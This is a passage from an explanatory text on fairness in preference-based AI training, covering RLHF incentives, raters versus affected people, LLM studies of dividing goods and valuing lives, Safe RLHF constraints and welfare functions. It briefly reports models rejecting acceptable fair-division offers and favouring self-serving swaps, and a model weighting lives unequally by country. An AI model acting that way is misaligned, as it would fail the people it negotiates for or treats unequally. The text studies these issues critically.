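One remedy is to ignore how strongly people say they feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that nobody gains by lying if the system settles each question separately, uses only which option each person prefers, and never lets a vote for an option count against that option. They find that RLHF has this property when its raters choose consistently and the system faces the same mix of two-option questions after training. This is consistent with the Borda result, where the incentive to lie about C arises because comparisons with B affect whether C beats A. Here, each vote affects only its own question.

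Removing the incentive to exaggerate can reduce total welfare, because a small group with a great deal at stake then counts for no more than its number of votes. The loss can be arbitrarily large in the worst case, though Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in their four datasets. A developer therefore has to judge whether raters are more likely to exaggerate or to have unusually strong needs.

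### Raters who disagree about fairness

Raters can disagree about fairness. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner and Ash (2024) asked online workers how a moderator should treat two comments that mentioned different social groups. The answers differed significantly by the raters' race, age, politics, education and LGBTQ+ identity, and classifiers trained on answers from different groups of raters also differed. The social groups mentioned in a comment strongly affected whether raters thought the treatment was fair.

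Lerner and Ash compared two ways of combining the answers. One classifier gave every answer equal weight, so groups that supplied more answers had more influence. The other approach trained a classifier for each demographic group, gave those classifiers equal weight, and performed better for people at the intersections of these groups. The result supports giving groups equal weight when the goal is to predict everyone's judgements, but it doesn't show which judgements about moderation are right. A classifier could represent every group of raters equally well and still remove one group's harmless comments more often than another's.

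### People who rated nothing

The people who rate a system's behaviour are often not the people it affects. Suppose a developer trains a navigation app on drivers' preferences. The app can send traffic along a main road or through a quiet street. Half of the drivers are in a hurry, and none of the raters live on the street.

| | Hurried drivers | Other drivers | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet street | 3 | 2 | −6 |
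| Main road | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Every driver prefers the quiet street, so it wins every comparison and proportional alignment would always choose it. It also has the higher sum, minimum and Nash product among the raters. Even a rule that minimized inequality between the drivers would not favour the main road, since the gap between them is 1 on either route. But if there are as many residents as drivers, the average across both groups is −1.75 with the quiet street and 0.75 with the main road.

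The drivers rating the answers all prefer the quiet street, so any rule that applies the Pareto principle to the raters must rank it first. Micha (2025) reports in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that Bradley-Terry models can violate this principle when the reward has to be a weighted sum of an answer's features. Such a model might therefore choose the main road, but only by accident. The quiet street is not a Pareto improvement once residents are counted, because it leaves them worse off.

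Adding residents to the raters would help only if the rule gave enough weight to the residents' loss. If they made up 30 per cent of raters, pooled comparisons would still favour the quiet street by 70 to 30, whereas maximin would choose the main road. The developer could instead ask drivers which route is best for everyone affected. Some might then choose the main road, but the residents' protection would depend on how much the drivers knew and cared about them. If all the drivers still chose the quiet street, protecting the residents would require information or a constraint from outside the drivers' ratings.

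## Language models asked to divide goods and compare lives

Developers train chatbots partly on people's preferences, so studying chatbots' decisions is another way to check whether such training produces fairness. The most direct tests ask chatbots to divide goods in problems that people have already answered.

### How much people give up for equality

*Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly* (Herreiner and Puppe, 2007) describes a questionnaire of up to ten problems, answered by 267 economics and law students in Bonn. Each problem had two or three recipients and three to six goods, and a table showed what each good was worth to each recipient. The students wrote down the division they considered fairest. They could not split a good between people, but they could throw it away. In eight problems they acted as impartial arbiters, and in the other two they imagined being one of the recipients.

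The table shows five of the problems. The numbers are the value each recipient gets. In every row, the division on the right is a Pareto improvement on the one on the left.

| Problem | More equal division | Students who chose it | Pareto improvement | Students who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49, 48 | **70.4%** | 49, 53 | 23.2% |
| 2 | 45, 45, 45 | **26.2%** | 47, 45, 52 | 12.7% |
| 4 | 31, 31, 31 | 16.5% | 32, 33, 32 | **64.4%** |
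| 5 | 45, 45, 45 | 9.3% | 52, 48, 51 | **50.0%** |
| 6 | 45, 45, 45 | **32.6%** | 48, 60, 52 | 28.1% |

In problem 1, most students threw away a good worth 5 to either person. This levelling down narrows the gap between the two people from 4 to 1. It also prevents envy, because if the second person received the good, the first would prefer the second's two goods to his own one. Herreiner and Puppe cannot tell which motive mattered.

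The students mostly accepted inequality when everyone gained and the gap stayed small, as in problems 4 and 5. In problem 6, everyone also gained, but the gap was 12, and slightly more students chose equality. Maximin does not explain these answers, because it never favours the division on the left.

Some answers may reflect a simple procedure more than a view about outcomes. When students explained their choices, they mostly described giving each person the good that person values most. In problems 1 and 4, this procedure produces the most popular division, with one good left over.

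### Four rules, four divisions

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) gave language models the same ten problems and also wrote a smaller one to distinguish the main ideas of fairness. We will call its recipients Ann and Ben, and its goods a lamp, a rug and a clock.

| | Lamp | Rug | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Ann | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| Value to Ben | 35 | 40 | 25 |

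Each of four rules leads to a different division.

| Rule | Ann gets | Ben gets | Value to Ann | Value to Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy-free | lamp | rug | 45 | 40 | 85 |
| Equitable | clock | lamp | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| Maximin | lamp | rug and clock | 45 | 65 | 110 |
| Largest total | lamp and clock | rug | 80 | 40 | 120 |

In the envy-free division, Ann gets the lamp, Ben gets the rug, and nobody gets the clock. Ann values the lamp at 45 and the rug at 20, while Ben values the rug at 40 and the lamp at 35, so neither would swap. If Ben also got the clock, Ann would envy him, because the rug and clock together are worth 55 to her. If Ann got it instead, Ben would envy her, because the lamp and clock together are worth 60 to him. No division of all three goods is envy-free.

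The equitable division gives each person a value of 35 and wastes the rug. Ann envies Ben, because she would rather have the lamp than the clock. Both would be better off under maximin, which raises the lower value to 45. Giving each good to whoever values it most produces the largest total value, but Ann then gets twice as much as Ben.

Throwing away all three goods would also leave no gap and no envy, so neither the equitable rule nor the envy-free rule is enough on its own.

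### What the models proposed

Hosseini and Khanna tested four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. They put each problem to each model 100 times and asked for the fairest division. The models first answered freely, then restated their answer in a fixed format. The table covers all ten problems and shows how often people and models proposed divisions that met each standard. One division can meet several standards.

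| | Equitable (%) | Envy-free (%) | Maximin (%) | Largest total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | **30.7** | 43.8 | 34.4 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 40.9 | 33.3 | 24.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.7 | 51.1 | 24.1 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.9 | 38.6 | 14.4 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.5 | 25.8 | 13.6 | 36.2 |

All four models proposed equitable divisions far less often than people did, and divisions with the largest total more often. GPT-4o came close to the human figures on the other two standards. In problem 6, where about a third of the students gave everyone 45, GPT-4o did so once in 100 attempts and the other models never did.

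Three problems also included some money, which students often used to even out the result. In problem 7, a natural division of the goods gave the recipients 45, 40 and 45, with 5 units of money still to hand out. Giving the money to the second person makes everyone equal and wastes nothing. Fifty-five per cent of the students proposed this, compared with 8 per cent of GPT-4o's answers, 2 per cent of Gemini's and none of the other two models' answers.

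Asking for the fairest division made some difference. When Hosseini and Khanna instead asked for "the most desirable" division or simply "an allocation", every model shifted towards the largest total. Telling a model to care about equality helped little. GPT-4o then produced a perfectly equal division about 17 per cent of the time, and the others hardly ever did.

### Choosing from a menu

The models may have failed to propose equal divisions because they could not find them. In their explanations, they described handing out goods one at a time to people who valued them highly, which rarely produces equality. The explanations also often contained mistakes in comparing numbers. To remove the need to search, Hosseini and Khanna gave the models four or five divisions to choose from for each of five problems.

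GPT-4o now chose the perfectly equal division more than 60 per cent of the time in every problem, and Claude did so more than 70 per cent of the time in four of the five. Gemini chose it in under 2 per cent of its answers and Llama in under 1 per cent. Another menu for problem 2 offered only unequal divisions, with gaps between 20 and 72. GPT-4o picked the smallest gap 89 per cent of the time, and Gemini picked the largest 93 per cent of the time. Difficulty in finding equal divisions could therefore explain much of GPT-4o's and Claude's earlier behaviour, but not Gemini's or Llama's.

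Given a menu, GPT-4o and Claude still chose differently from people. In problem 5, both selected equality more than 80 per cent of the time, although the menu included a division worth 52, 48 and 51, which was better for everyone than equality. Half of the students had proposed that division, and only 9 per cent had proposed equality. The comparison isn't exact because the students had no menu, but the models seemed to favour equality too much in this format, after seeming too tolerant of inequality in the other.

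This matters for preference-based learning because raters in RLHF mostly compare finished answers. From such comparisons, a model could learn to recognize a division that people consider fair without learning how to work one out. A developer who tested the model only by having it choose from a menu of divisions would not notice that it lacked this second ability.

Details that have nothing to do with fairness also changed the answers. Hosseini and Khanna shuffled the order of the goods and the recipients in two problems, and the most common answer changed at least once for every model except GPT-4o. When they asked for the fixed format immediately, without a free answer first, the most common answer changed in three of the ten problems for GPT-4o and in seven for Claude. With this format, Gemini gave the division that is better for everyone in problem 5 in 99 of 100 attempts, but only 7 times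 after the researchers listed the goods in another order.

### Judging one's own share

Newer models follow rules more consistently, but their judgments are no closer to people's. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with 150 people, most of them in the United States and Canada, who had taken part in an earlier study. Each person imagined being one of four pirates dividing ten items and judged ten divisions in turn. Each model received the same questions in the same order and gave about 1,500 answers.

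In one version, the pirate learns that the whole treasure is worth $236 to her and that her own share is worth $73, then says whether this is acceptable. In other versions she also sees what the other pirates received, or what they think their shares are worth. Some versions replace the question about acceptability with an offer to swap shares with another pirate, and Han and colleagues count refusing to swap as judging the share fair.

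The divisions met standards of different strengths:

- **Envy-free:** no pirate prefers another's share.
- **Proportional:** every pirate gets at least a quarter of the treasure's value, by her own reckoning.
- **Maximin share:** every pirate gets at least what she could guarantee herself by sorting the items into four piles and taking the worst one.
- **Envy-free up to one item:** any envy would disappear if one item were removed from the other pirate's share.

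When items cannot be split, a person's maximin share can be smaller than an equal fraction of the total value. Suppose two people divide three items that one of them values at 50, 30 and 30. Half of the total is 55, but the most even split she can make is 50 and 60, so her maximin share is 50. In the questions that tested the two weakest standards, the pirate fell short of an equal share or envied someone. She received less than a quarter of the value in the maximin-share questions, and she envied someone in the questions about envy up to one item.

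The table shows how often four of the models gave the same answer as the matching person, and how often people and models judged each kind of division fair.

| | Agreement with people (%) | Envy-free (%) | Proportional (%) | Maximin share (%) | Envy-free up to one item (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 80.8 | 66.3 | 46.0 | 39.2 |
| Phi-4-14B | 67.4 | 97.1 | 64.0 | 19.3 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 62.8 | 81.7 | 58.3 | 42.0 | 34.2 |
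| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.2 | 96.3 | 48.0 | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 60.9 | 100.0 | 47.3 | 0.7 | 4.2 |

Of the other three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people 62.3 per cent of the time, Gemma-3-27B 55.7 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 55.1 per cent. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the study, agreed less often than Phi-4-14B, a much smaller one. The models agreed with people most when the pirate's share was very large or very small, which is also when people agreed most with one another.

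GPT-5.6-Terra accepted every envy-free division but almost none that met only the maximin share, while people accepted nearly half of those. Han and colleagues warn against treating this strictness as caution. When goods cannot be split, a perfectly fair division often doesn't exist, so a system negotiating for someone could reject an offer that person would have accepted.

The model plays one of the recipients, so demanding a higher standard of fairness also means demanding more for itself. The version that offers swaps and shows everyone's valuations helps to separate concern for fairness from self-interest. Han and colleagues count how often people and models made each kind of swap when it was available.

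| Who gains from the swap | People (%) | GPT-5.6-Terra (%) | DeepSeek-R1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the chooser | 71.7 | 99.5 | 34.8 |
| Both pirates | 47.5 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Only the other pirate | 17.1 | 0 | 0 |

Every model took most of the swaps that helped both sides, and six of the seven never gave up value to help the other pirate. People gave up value about one time in six, although some may have misread the numbers. Four models were significantly more likely than people to make swaps that helped only themselves, but DeepSeek-R1 made such swaps half as often as people did.

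Refusing to swap is an imperfect measure of whether someone thinks her share is fair, because she can think it fair and still want a better one. Shares counted as fair in 73 per cent of cases when people were asked whether their share was acceptable, but in only 31 per cent when they were offered a swap.

The wording also affected how models reasoned. Han and colleagues had another language model classify the written reasoning of three models. When the pirate saw only her own share, the models mostly checked whether it reached a quarter of the total. When the question offered a swap, they mostly considered only their own gain, unless the division was envy-free. A developer may thus unintentionally choose a standard of fairness by how they word the question.

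### Training on people's judgements of fairness

If models judge fairness differently from people, the obvious remedy is to train them on people's judgements. Han and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning Phi-4-14B and Gemma-3-27B, which meant continuing the models' training on 1,190 of the human answers. They then tested the models on 310 answers to questions left out of the training.

| Agreement with people | Before (%) | After (%) |
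|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-14B, all questions | 46.0 | 72.8 |
| Phi-4-14B, acceptability with all shares visible | 27.4 | 79.5 |
| Phi-4-14B, the same with everyone's valuations | 5.7 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B, all questions | 55.7 | 49.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B, swaps with only its own valuations | 70.1 | 16.4 |

Phi-4's score rose a lot, but in the two acceptability versions in the table it answered "Yes" every time. Most people had said yes, so these answers scored well without distinguishing fair shares from unfair ones. For comparison, always giving the most common human answer to each question would have scored 81.4 per cent overall. Gemma became much worse at the questions about swaps.

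Suppose 65 per cent of people accept a share. A model that learned this figure exactly would still answer "Yes" every time if it always gave its most probable answer, so identical answers don't prove that a model has learned nothing else. But a model that had learned to tell the questions apart should have answered "No" where most people did. Developers can check by looking at the probabilities a model assigns as well as its answers.

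Han and colleagues blame the small dataset and do not conclude that fine-tuning must always fail. They also trained the models to reproduce people's answers directly, without a reward model, so the result is only indirect evidence about RLHF. It does show that a higher rate of agreement can come from copying the majority, which would not help someone in the minority.

### Exchange rates between lives

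Questions about dividing goods reveal little about how a model would treat people from different countries. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for differences in that treatment by asking language models which of two states of the world they preferred, with only "A" or "B" allowed as an answer. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, then fitted utilities to the answers with a formula that, like Bradley-Terry, converts differences in utility into probabilities of choice.

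Some outcomes involved saving different numbers of people from different countries. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve

$$U(N) = a\ln N + b$$

where $N$ is the number of people, $b$ is the utility of saving one person and $a$ measures how much the utility rises with the number. An exchange rate is the number of people from one country whose rescue has the same utility as saving one person from another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life.

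Taken at face value, this is a serious failure of impartiality, but the size of the ratio depends on how strongly the model responds to numbers. If two countries have the same $a$, the exchange rate is $e^{d/a}$, where $d$ is the gap in utility between saving one person from each. If $a = 1$, a rate of ten to one requires a gap of about 2.3. If each utility also has random variation with a standard deviation of 1, the model would pick the favoured country's citizen about 95 per cent of the time in a one-against-one choice. But if $a = 0.2$, a gap of only 0.46 gives the same rate, and the model would pick the favoured citizen about 63 per cent of the time. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a strong bias between countries or from a weak bias in a model that responds weakly to numbers. The weak response to numbers might be just as dangerous in a real decision, but it needs a different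 remedy.

As in the Moral Machine, the format also excluded the answer that the lives are equally valuable, so the fitted utilities may partly reflect how the model breaks ties. Asking each question in both orders cancels out a tendency to pick the first option, but a model that always does so will then look indifferent even though it may not value the lives equally.

The wording also allows a model to prefer the news that people were saved in a poor country because it suggests that medical care there has improved, without ranking the people themselves. A stronger test would offer equality as an answer, ask who should receive a particular treatment, and check whether the same pattern appears in the model's actions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models would need to be tested to find out whether they have the same exchange rates.

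### Did preference training cause any of this?

None of these results shows what preference training contributed, because a finished model's answer could come from any stage of its training. A language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, which contains textbook rules for dividing goods and writers' attitudes to different countries. Developers then train it on example answers, on preferences and, in some cases, on rules they have written.

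Han and colleagues found some evidence that later training can change a model's standard of fairness. DeepSeek-70B is Llama 3.3 70B further trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1. It accepted several kinds of weaker division more often than either of those models, and its acceptance rates were closer to people's. However, this training taught it to imitate another model's answers, so the change does not isolate the effect of preference-based learning.

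The evidence about opinions is more direct. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put American survey questions to models with and without training on human feedback. Models with this training gave answers closer to those of liberal, well-educated and wealthier Americans. The study did not test how models divide goods, and the models also differed in ways other than this training.

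A direct test would give the same division problems to one model just before and just after its preference training. The test would need both open questions and menus of divisions to choose from, because the earlier version may be worse at following instructions, and a change in the divisions the model proposes could reflect better calculation rather than a different view of fairness. Repeating the training and the test with raters who hold different views of fairness would show whether the raters' standards carry over to the model.

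## Adding fairness as a constraint, a welfare function or a written rule

A developer who doubts that a model will learn fairness from its raters can add it directly by constraining what the model may do, changing the welfare function that combines people's rewards, or writing rules for the model to follow. Constraints and welfare functions are easiest to compare in an example small enough to solve exactly.

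### Twelve hours for two people

Suppose a scheduler divides 12 hours on a shared machine between two people, A and B. A reward model trained on their choices gives 3 points for each hour A gets and 1 point for each hour B gets. Assume for now that the points correctly measure how much each person benefits.

| Method | Hours for A | Hours for B | Benefit to A | Benefit to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
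| Plain sum | 12 | 0 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Sum with a floor of 4 hours each | 8 | 4 | 24 | 4 | 28 |
| Nash product | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Maximin | 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 18 |

The plain sum gives A everything, because moving an hour from B to A always adds 2 points. The floor guarantees B 4 hours and leaves A the rest. The Nash product splits the hours equally, even though A gains three times as many points from each hour. Maximin gives B three hours for every hour A gets, so each gains 9 points.

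The developer could instead subtract a penalty for the gap between A's points and B's. Moving an hour from A to B lowers the total by 2 and, as long as A is ahead, narrows the gap by 4. If the penalty has weight $w$, the move changes the score by $4w - 2$. If the weight is below 0.5, every such move lowers the score, so A gets all 12 hours. If it is above 0.5, each move raises the score until the gap closes, so A gets 3 hours and B gets 9. At exactly 0.5, every division that gives A between 3 and 12 hours has the same score. No weight makes 8 hours for A and 4 for B the only best division. The division jumps at 0.5 because each extra hour is worth as many points as the last. If extra hours were worth less and less, the division would change more gradually as the weight increased.

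### When the learned reward is wrong

Now suppose the reward model assigns 9 points an hour to A, although her true benefit is still 3. This could happen if A answered comparisons more consistently than B, since consistent answers push Bradley-Terry scores further apart. The table shows the new divisions and the true benefits they produce.

| Method | Hours for A and B before | Hours for A and B after | True benefit to A | True benefit to B |
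|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 12, 0 | 12, 0 | 36 | 0 |
| Sum with a floor of 4 hours each | 8, 4 | 8, 4 | 24 | 4 |
| Nash product | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 18 | 6 |
| Maximin | 3, 9 | 1.2, 10.8 | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Gap penalty with weight 0.6 | 3, 9 | 12, 0 | 36 | 0 |

Maximin now gives A too little. According to the learned rewards, both people get 10.8 points, but A actually gets 3.6. MaxMin-RLHF, which applies maximin to groups' learned rewards, can make the same error. The penalty can instead give A too much. Moving an hour from A to B now appears to reduce the total by 8 points and narrow the gap by 10, so the threshold rises to 0.8. A developer who had chosen 0.6 to make the two people equal would give A everything.

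Errors of scale don't change which division maximizes the Nash product, but errors in the zero point can. If the model wrongly added 6 points to B's total regardless of how many hours she received, the product would be largest with 9 hours for A and 3 for B. This error is easy to make because comparisons don't determine the zero point.

The floor still protects B because it is set in hours, which the scheduler can measure without the reward model. A floor of 4 points would be less secure, because if the model overestimated B's reward by a factor of two, 2 hours would appear to meet the floor.

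A floor on hours also leaves out information that may be correct. If B could use only 2 hours and would gladly trade the other 2 for a coffee, a strict floor would forbid a deal that both people want. Kaplow and Shavell's proof, discussed in the fruit case, covers such conflicts.

### Putting a price on a shortfall

The scheduler can simply discard divisions below the floor. A neural network's behaviour comes from training, so developers usually enforce a constraint by putting a price on breaking it. The price is called a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$. If A gets $h$ hours, the scheduler maximizes

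$$3h + (12 - h) + \lambda\big((12 - h) - 4\big)$$

The last part rewards hours for B above the floor and penalizes a shortfall. During training, the developer's algorithm alternates between improving the schedule and adjusting $\lambda$, which it raises when B gets less than 4 hours and lowers when she gets more.

When the multiplier $\lambda$ is zero, A gets all 12 hours and B is 4 short, so $\lambda$ rises. An hour for B is worth $1 + \lambda$, so once $\lambda$ passes 2, B's hours are worth more than A's, which are worth 3 each, and B starts to get hours. $\lambda$ settles around 2. If A's reward is wrongly set at 9, $\lambda$ settles around 8 instead, and B still gets her 4 hours. If a developer had fixed $\lambda$ at 2, the same error would have given A all 12 hours.

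However, at the right multiplier every division of the hours scores the same, so training can swing between giving B all the hours and giving her none. If B gets 12 hours in one schedule out of three and nothing in the other two, she averages 4 and the constraint is met. That might suit someone running a long computation, but not someone who needs dialysis. Skalse and Abate's theorem, from the kidney case, explains why no fixed reward can enforce the constraint in general. The theorem doesn't rule out training with a multiplier, because the reward then changes during training.

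### A separate model for harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used this method to make a chatbot less harmful. Raters compared answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also labelled each answer safe or unsafe, with "safe" meaning that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Asking about the two qualities separately raised agreement between raters from 62 per cent, for a single overall preference, to 69 per cent on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety.

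The helpfulness comparisons trained an ordinary reward model, and the other data trained a second model that predicts a cost. The safe and unsafe labels give the cost a zero point, which comparisons alone cannot do. Training pushes the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, so a limit on the cost has a definite meaning. A developer who wanted to set a minimum level of welfare for each person could similarly ask people whether an outcome is acceptable, as well as which of two outcomes they prefer.

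The chatbot then learns to maximize its reward while keeping its average cost below a limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the combined objective as the expected value of $r - \lambda(c - d)$, where $r$ is the reward, $c$ the cost and $d$ the limit. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images, gives the rule for updating the price:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha \lambda_k J_C$$

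Here $J_C$ is a running estimate of how far the average cost exceeds the limit, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. Using the logarithm keeps the multiplier positive.

Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a small language model, through three rounds of this training. Human raters judged 53.08 per cent of its answers to the test questions harmful before the training and 2.45 per cent afterwards. The raters also found the later answers more helpful. The gains in the model's ratings imply that people would prefer the final model to the original about 89 per cent of the time for helpfulness and 80 per cent for harmlessness. The researchers also searched for questions that produced harmful answers and added them to the training in later rounds, so the penalty for harmful answers was not the only cause of the improvement.

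To isolate the effect of adjusting the weight on the cost, Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the adjustable weight, as judged by GPT-4.

The constraint applies only to the average harm score across answers. If nine answers score −1 and one scores 5, the average is −0.4, which is below zero even though one answer is seriously harmful. Dai and colleagues initially aim to keep every answer safe, but they constrain the average instead because a guarantee for every answer is hard to achieve in training. A constraint on average welfare would have the same weakness, since high welfare for the majority could offset low welfare for a minority. The developer would need a separate constraint for each group, each with its own penalty weight.

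*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the finished model meets its constraint, and extends the method to add a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes other successors to Safe RLHF. One constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, and another applies the trade-off while the model generates answers, without changing the model itself.

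None of these methods controls how a system divides benefits, but Safe RLHF shows that a separate constraint can be based on people's judgements. Raters labelled responses for harm, while the researchers decided to make harm a constraint and set the limit.

### Learning rewards through a welfare function

In *Fairness in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Sinha and Cao (2023) put fairness into the formula that links rewards to choices. Their reward model gives each option a separate score for each person or goal. A welfare function combines these scores into one number, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses that number to predict which option a rater will choose. The system then learns to maximize the same welfare function.

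*Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the generalized Gini welfare function, which sorts people's utilities from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight. Putting almost all the weight on the lowest utility produces maximin, while equal weights produce the plain sum.

Siddique and colleagues halve the weight at each step, so with two people the lower utility gets a weight of 1 and the higher gets 1/2. These weights would not help B, because giving A all 12 hours scores $1 \times 0 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 36 = 18$, while the equal outcome, with 9 points each, scores 13.5. The scheduler would favour the equal outcome only if the weight on the lower utility were more than three times the weight on the higher, or more than nine times with the wrongly learned reward. For two people, Gini welfare is equivalent to a penalty on the gap,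 so the scheduler's choice jumps in the same way.

The researchers tested the method on three simulated tasks: protecting sea otters and the abalone they eat, collecting three kinds of resource, and controlling traffic lights at a four-way junction. In all three, it produced higher welfare and more even results than ordinary preference-based learning. At the junction, total waiting time rose slightly because the lights gave more priority to roads with fewer cars.

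Programs generated the preferences in these tests, and Siddique and colleagues describe those preferences as based on welfare. The results therefore show that the system can learn a fairness standard its raters already apply, but not that human raters apply it. Siddique, Sinha and Cao (2026) made the simulated raters short-sighted and error-prone in *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, and report that the method still balanced efficiency and equality.

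Impartiality also limits what a developer can learn from the choices. Because the Gini function passes the name-swapping test, a reward model that swapped A's and B's scores throughout would predict every choice equally well. This does no harm while the system maximizes Gini welfare, but a developer who later wanted to set a minimum for B could not tell from the choices which scores were B's.

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a separate reward model for each rater. In one test, replacing the weighted sum of two raters' rewards with Gini welfare gave comparable returns when training a simulated running robot. Both raters were programs with similar priorities, one weighting two goals at 60 and 40 per cent and the other at 40 and 60, so the test provides little evidence about harder conflicts.

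### Choosing how much equality to require

A developer who wants something between the plain sum and maximin can use a function that changes gradually. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, add up the following score for each person, where $x$ is the person's utility:

$$U_\alpha(x) = \frac{x^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}$$

When $\alpha = 1$, the score is $\ln x$ instead. The function is the plain sum at $\alpha = 0$ and ranks outcomes as the Nash product does at $\alpha = 1$. It approaches maximin as $\alpha$ grows. In the scheduler, the ratio of A's hours to B's is $3^{1/\alpha - 1}$, which gives the following divisions.

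| $\alpha$ | Correct reward: hours for A and B | A's reward wrongly 9: hours for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9, 3 | 10.8, 1.2 |
| 1 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| 2 | 4.4, 7.6 | 3, 9 |

The division changes smoothly with $\alpha$, but it depends on the relative scale of the two rewards unless $\alpha$ is 1. The same mistake in that scale favours A when $\alpha$ is below 1 and B when it is above 1.

Xu and colleagues report that in Clean Up and Commons Harvest, the games described in the first section, agents trained with this function earned more in total, and shared it more fairly, than agents trained to maximize the total. Fairness does not always lower the total in such games, because agents depend on one another to keep the resource going. The scheduler has no such dependence, so every step towards equality lowers the total.

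Writing fairness into the objective doesn't guarantee that training achieves it. In the simulated farm described in the kidney case, the agent trained on Gini welfare from the start protected the least-harvested crop. But when Siddique and colleagues trained agents on the same objective with two other learning algorithms, that crop's harvest averaged 0.00 and 0.05, no better than without the welfare function. Developers therefore have to measure what each person receives, whatever objective they use.

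Some methods postpone the choice of how much equality to require. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) trains one network to follow many weightings, so that users can choose among fair policies afterwards. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that rules out only clearly worse distributions. The test adds up utilities starting with the worst-off person and rejects a distribution if another has running totals that are never lower and sometimes higher. The paper applies this method to transport planning in Xi'an and Amsterdam.

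In the scheduler, this test rejects every division that gives A fewer than 3 hours, because giving her 3 would raise both the lowest utility and the total. It keeps every division that gives her 3 to 12 hours, including the one that leaves B with nothing, so someone still has to choose among them.

### Can a fairness constraint hurt everyone?

Many fairness constraints limit the gap between groups instead of guaranteeing each group a minimum. In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Lily Hu and Yiling Chen (2020) studied such constraints on programs that sort people into categories and proved that a stricter constraint can leave every group worse off. A developer who always prefers the smaller gap will therefore sometimes violate the Pareto principle.

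For example, a hypothetical bank chooses the most profitable of three lending rules that satisfy a limit on the gap in approval rates between two groups. Applicants from both groups benefit from approval.

| Rule | Group X approved | Group Y approved | Gap | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 100 |
| 2 | 35% | 30% | 5 points | 80 |
| 3 | 60% | 55% | 5 points | 70 |

If the law allows a gap of 20 points, the bank uses rule 1. If it allows only 10, the bank switches to rule 2, and both groups get fewer loans. Rule 3 has the same gap as rule 2 and is better for both groups, but it is less profitable. The constraint limits the gap, but the bank's objective doesn't include how many people in either group get loans.

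A floor on each group's result avoids this problem. If raising the floor changes the decision, some group must have been below the new floor, and that group now gains. For example, a minimum approval rate of 50 per cent for each group would require rule 3. Others may still lose a great deal, as A does in the scheduler, but raising the floor cannot make everyone worse off on the measure it applies to. Hu and Chen's result is therefore a strong objection to shrinking gaps for their own sake, but a weak one to guaranteeing minimums.

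### Fairness in the decision-maker's objective

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that fairness should affect how a decision-maker uses predictions, not how the predictions are made. They consider a college that wants to admit students who will succeed and also more students from a disadvantaged group. If two applicants have the same test score but one comes from a group whose members rarely get coaching, she may be more likely to succeed than the other. A program that cannot use group membership will underestimate her. The college does better by predicting each applicant's success as accurately as possible, ranking applicants within each group, and then deciding how many to admit from each. Using records of American students, they found that hiding race from the program reduced both the quality and the diversity of the class it selected.

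By this argument, the scheduler's developer should keep the learned reward estimates at 3 and 1 and choose a welfare function that reflects how much she cares about equality. If she instead corrected the unfairness by raising B's reward from 1 to 3, the model would misstate how much B benefits.

This is good advice when the estimates are accurate, but when the estimate of A's reward was wrong, maximin and the gap penalty both carried the error into the schedule. A floor on hours limited the damage even if nobody noticed the error. Kidney exchanges that use public preferences only to break ties limit the effect of errors in the same way.

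The argument also depends on the decision-maker wanting to be fair. A bank may not want to be, and lawmakers cannot write its objective. They can, however, require a minimum or forbid certain distinctions, as Germany did for driverless cars. Such a rule can make predictions less accurate, as Kleinberg and colleagues warn, but it is easier to check whether a company follows the rule than whether it gives fairness enough weight.

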